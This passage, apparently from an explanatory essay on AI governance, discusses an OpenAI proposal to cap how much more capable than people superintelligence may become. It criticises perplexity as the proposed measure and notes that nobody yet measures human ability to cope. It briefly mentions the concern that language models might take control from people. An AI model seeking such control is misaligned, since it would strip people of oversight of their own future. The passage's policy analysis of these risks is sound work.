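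Only the last row would hold AI back until people adapt, and so far nothing technical guarantees it. OpenAI has come closest to proposing it as a rule. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. In the lag model, if AI's demands could never exceed three times what people had adapted to, people would always be adapted to at least a third of those demands. They could raise the limit by improving themselves or their institutions, so AI companies would have a reason to help them.

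Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They suggest measuring AI by its perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But tests by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues showed that even small language models could already predict the next piece of a text better than people in 2022, long before anyone worried that such models might take control. Perplexity can be used to compare models, but it doesn't measure how well a parliament understands them. A limit that moves with people's ability to cope would need a measure of that ability, and nobody has one yet.
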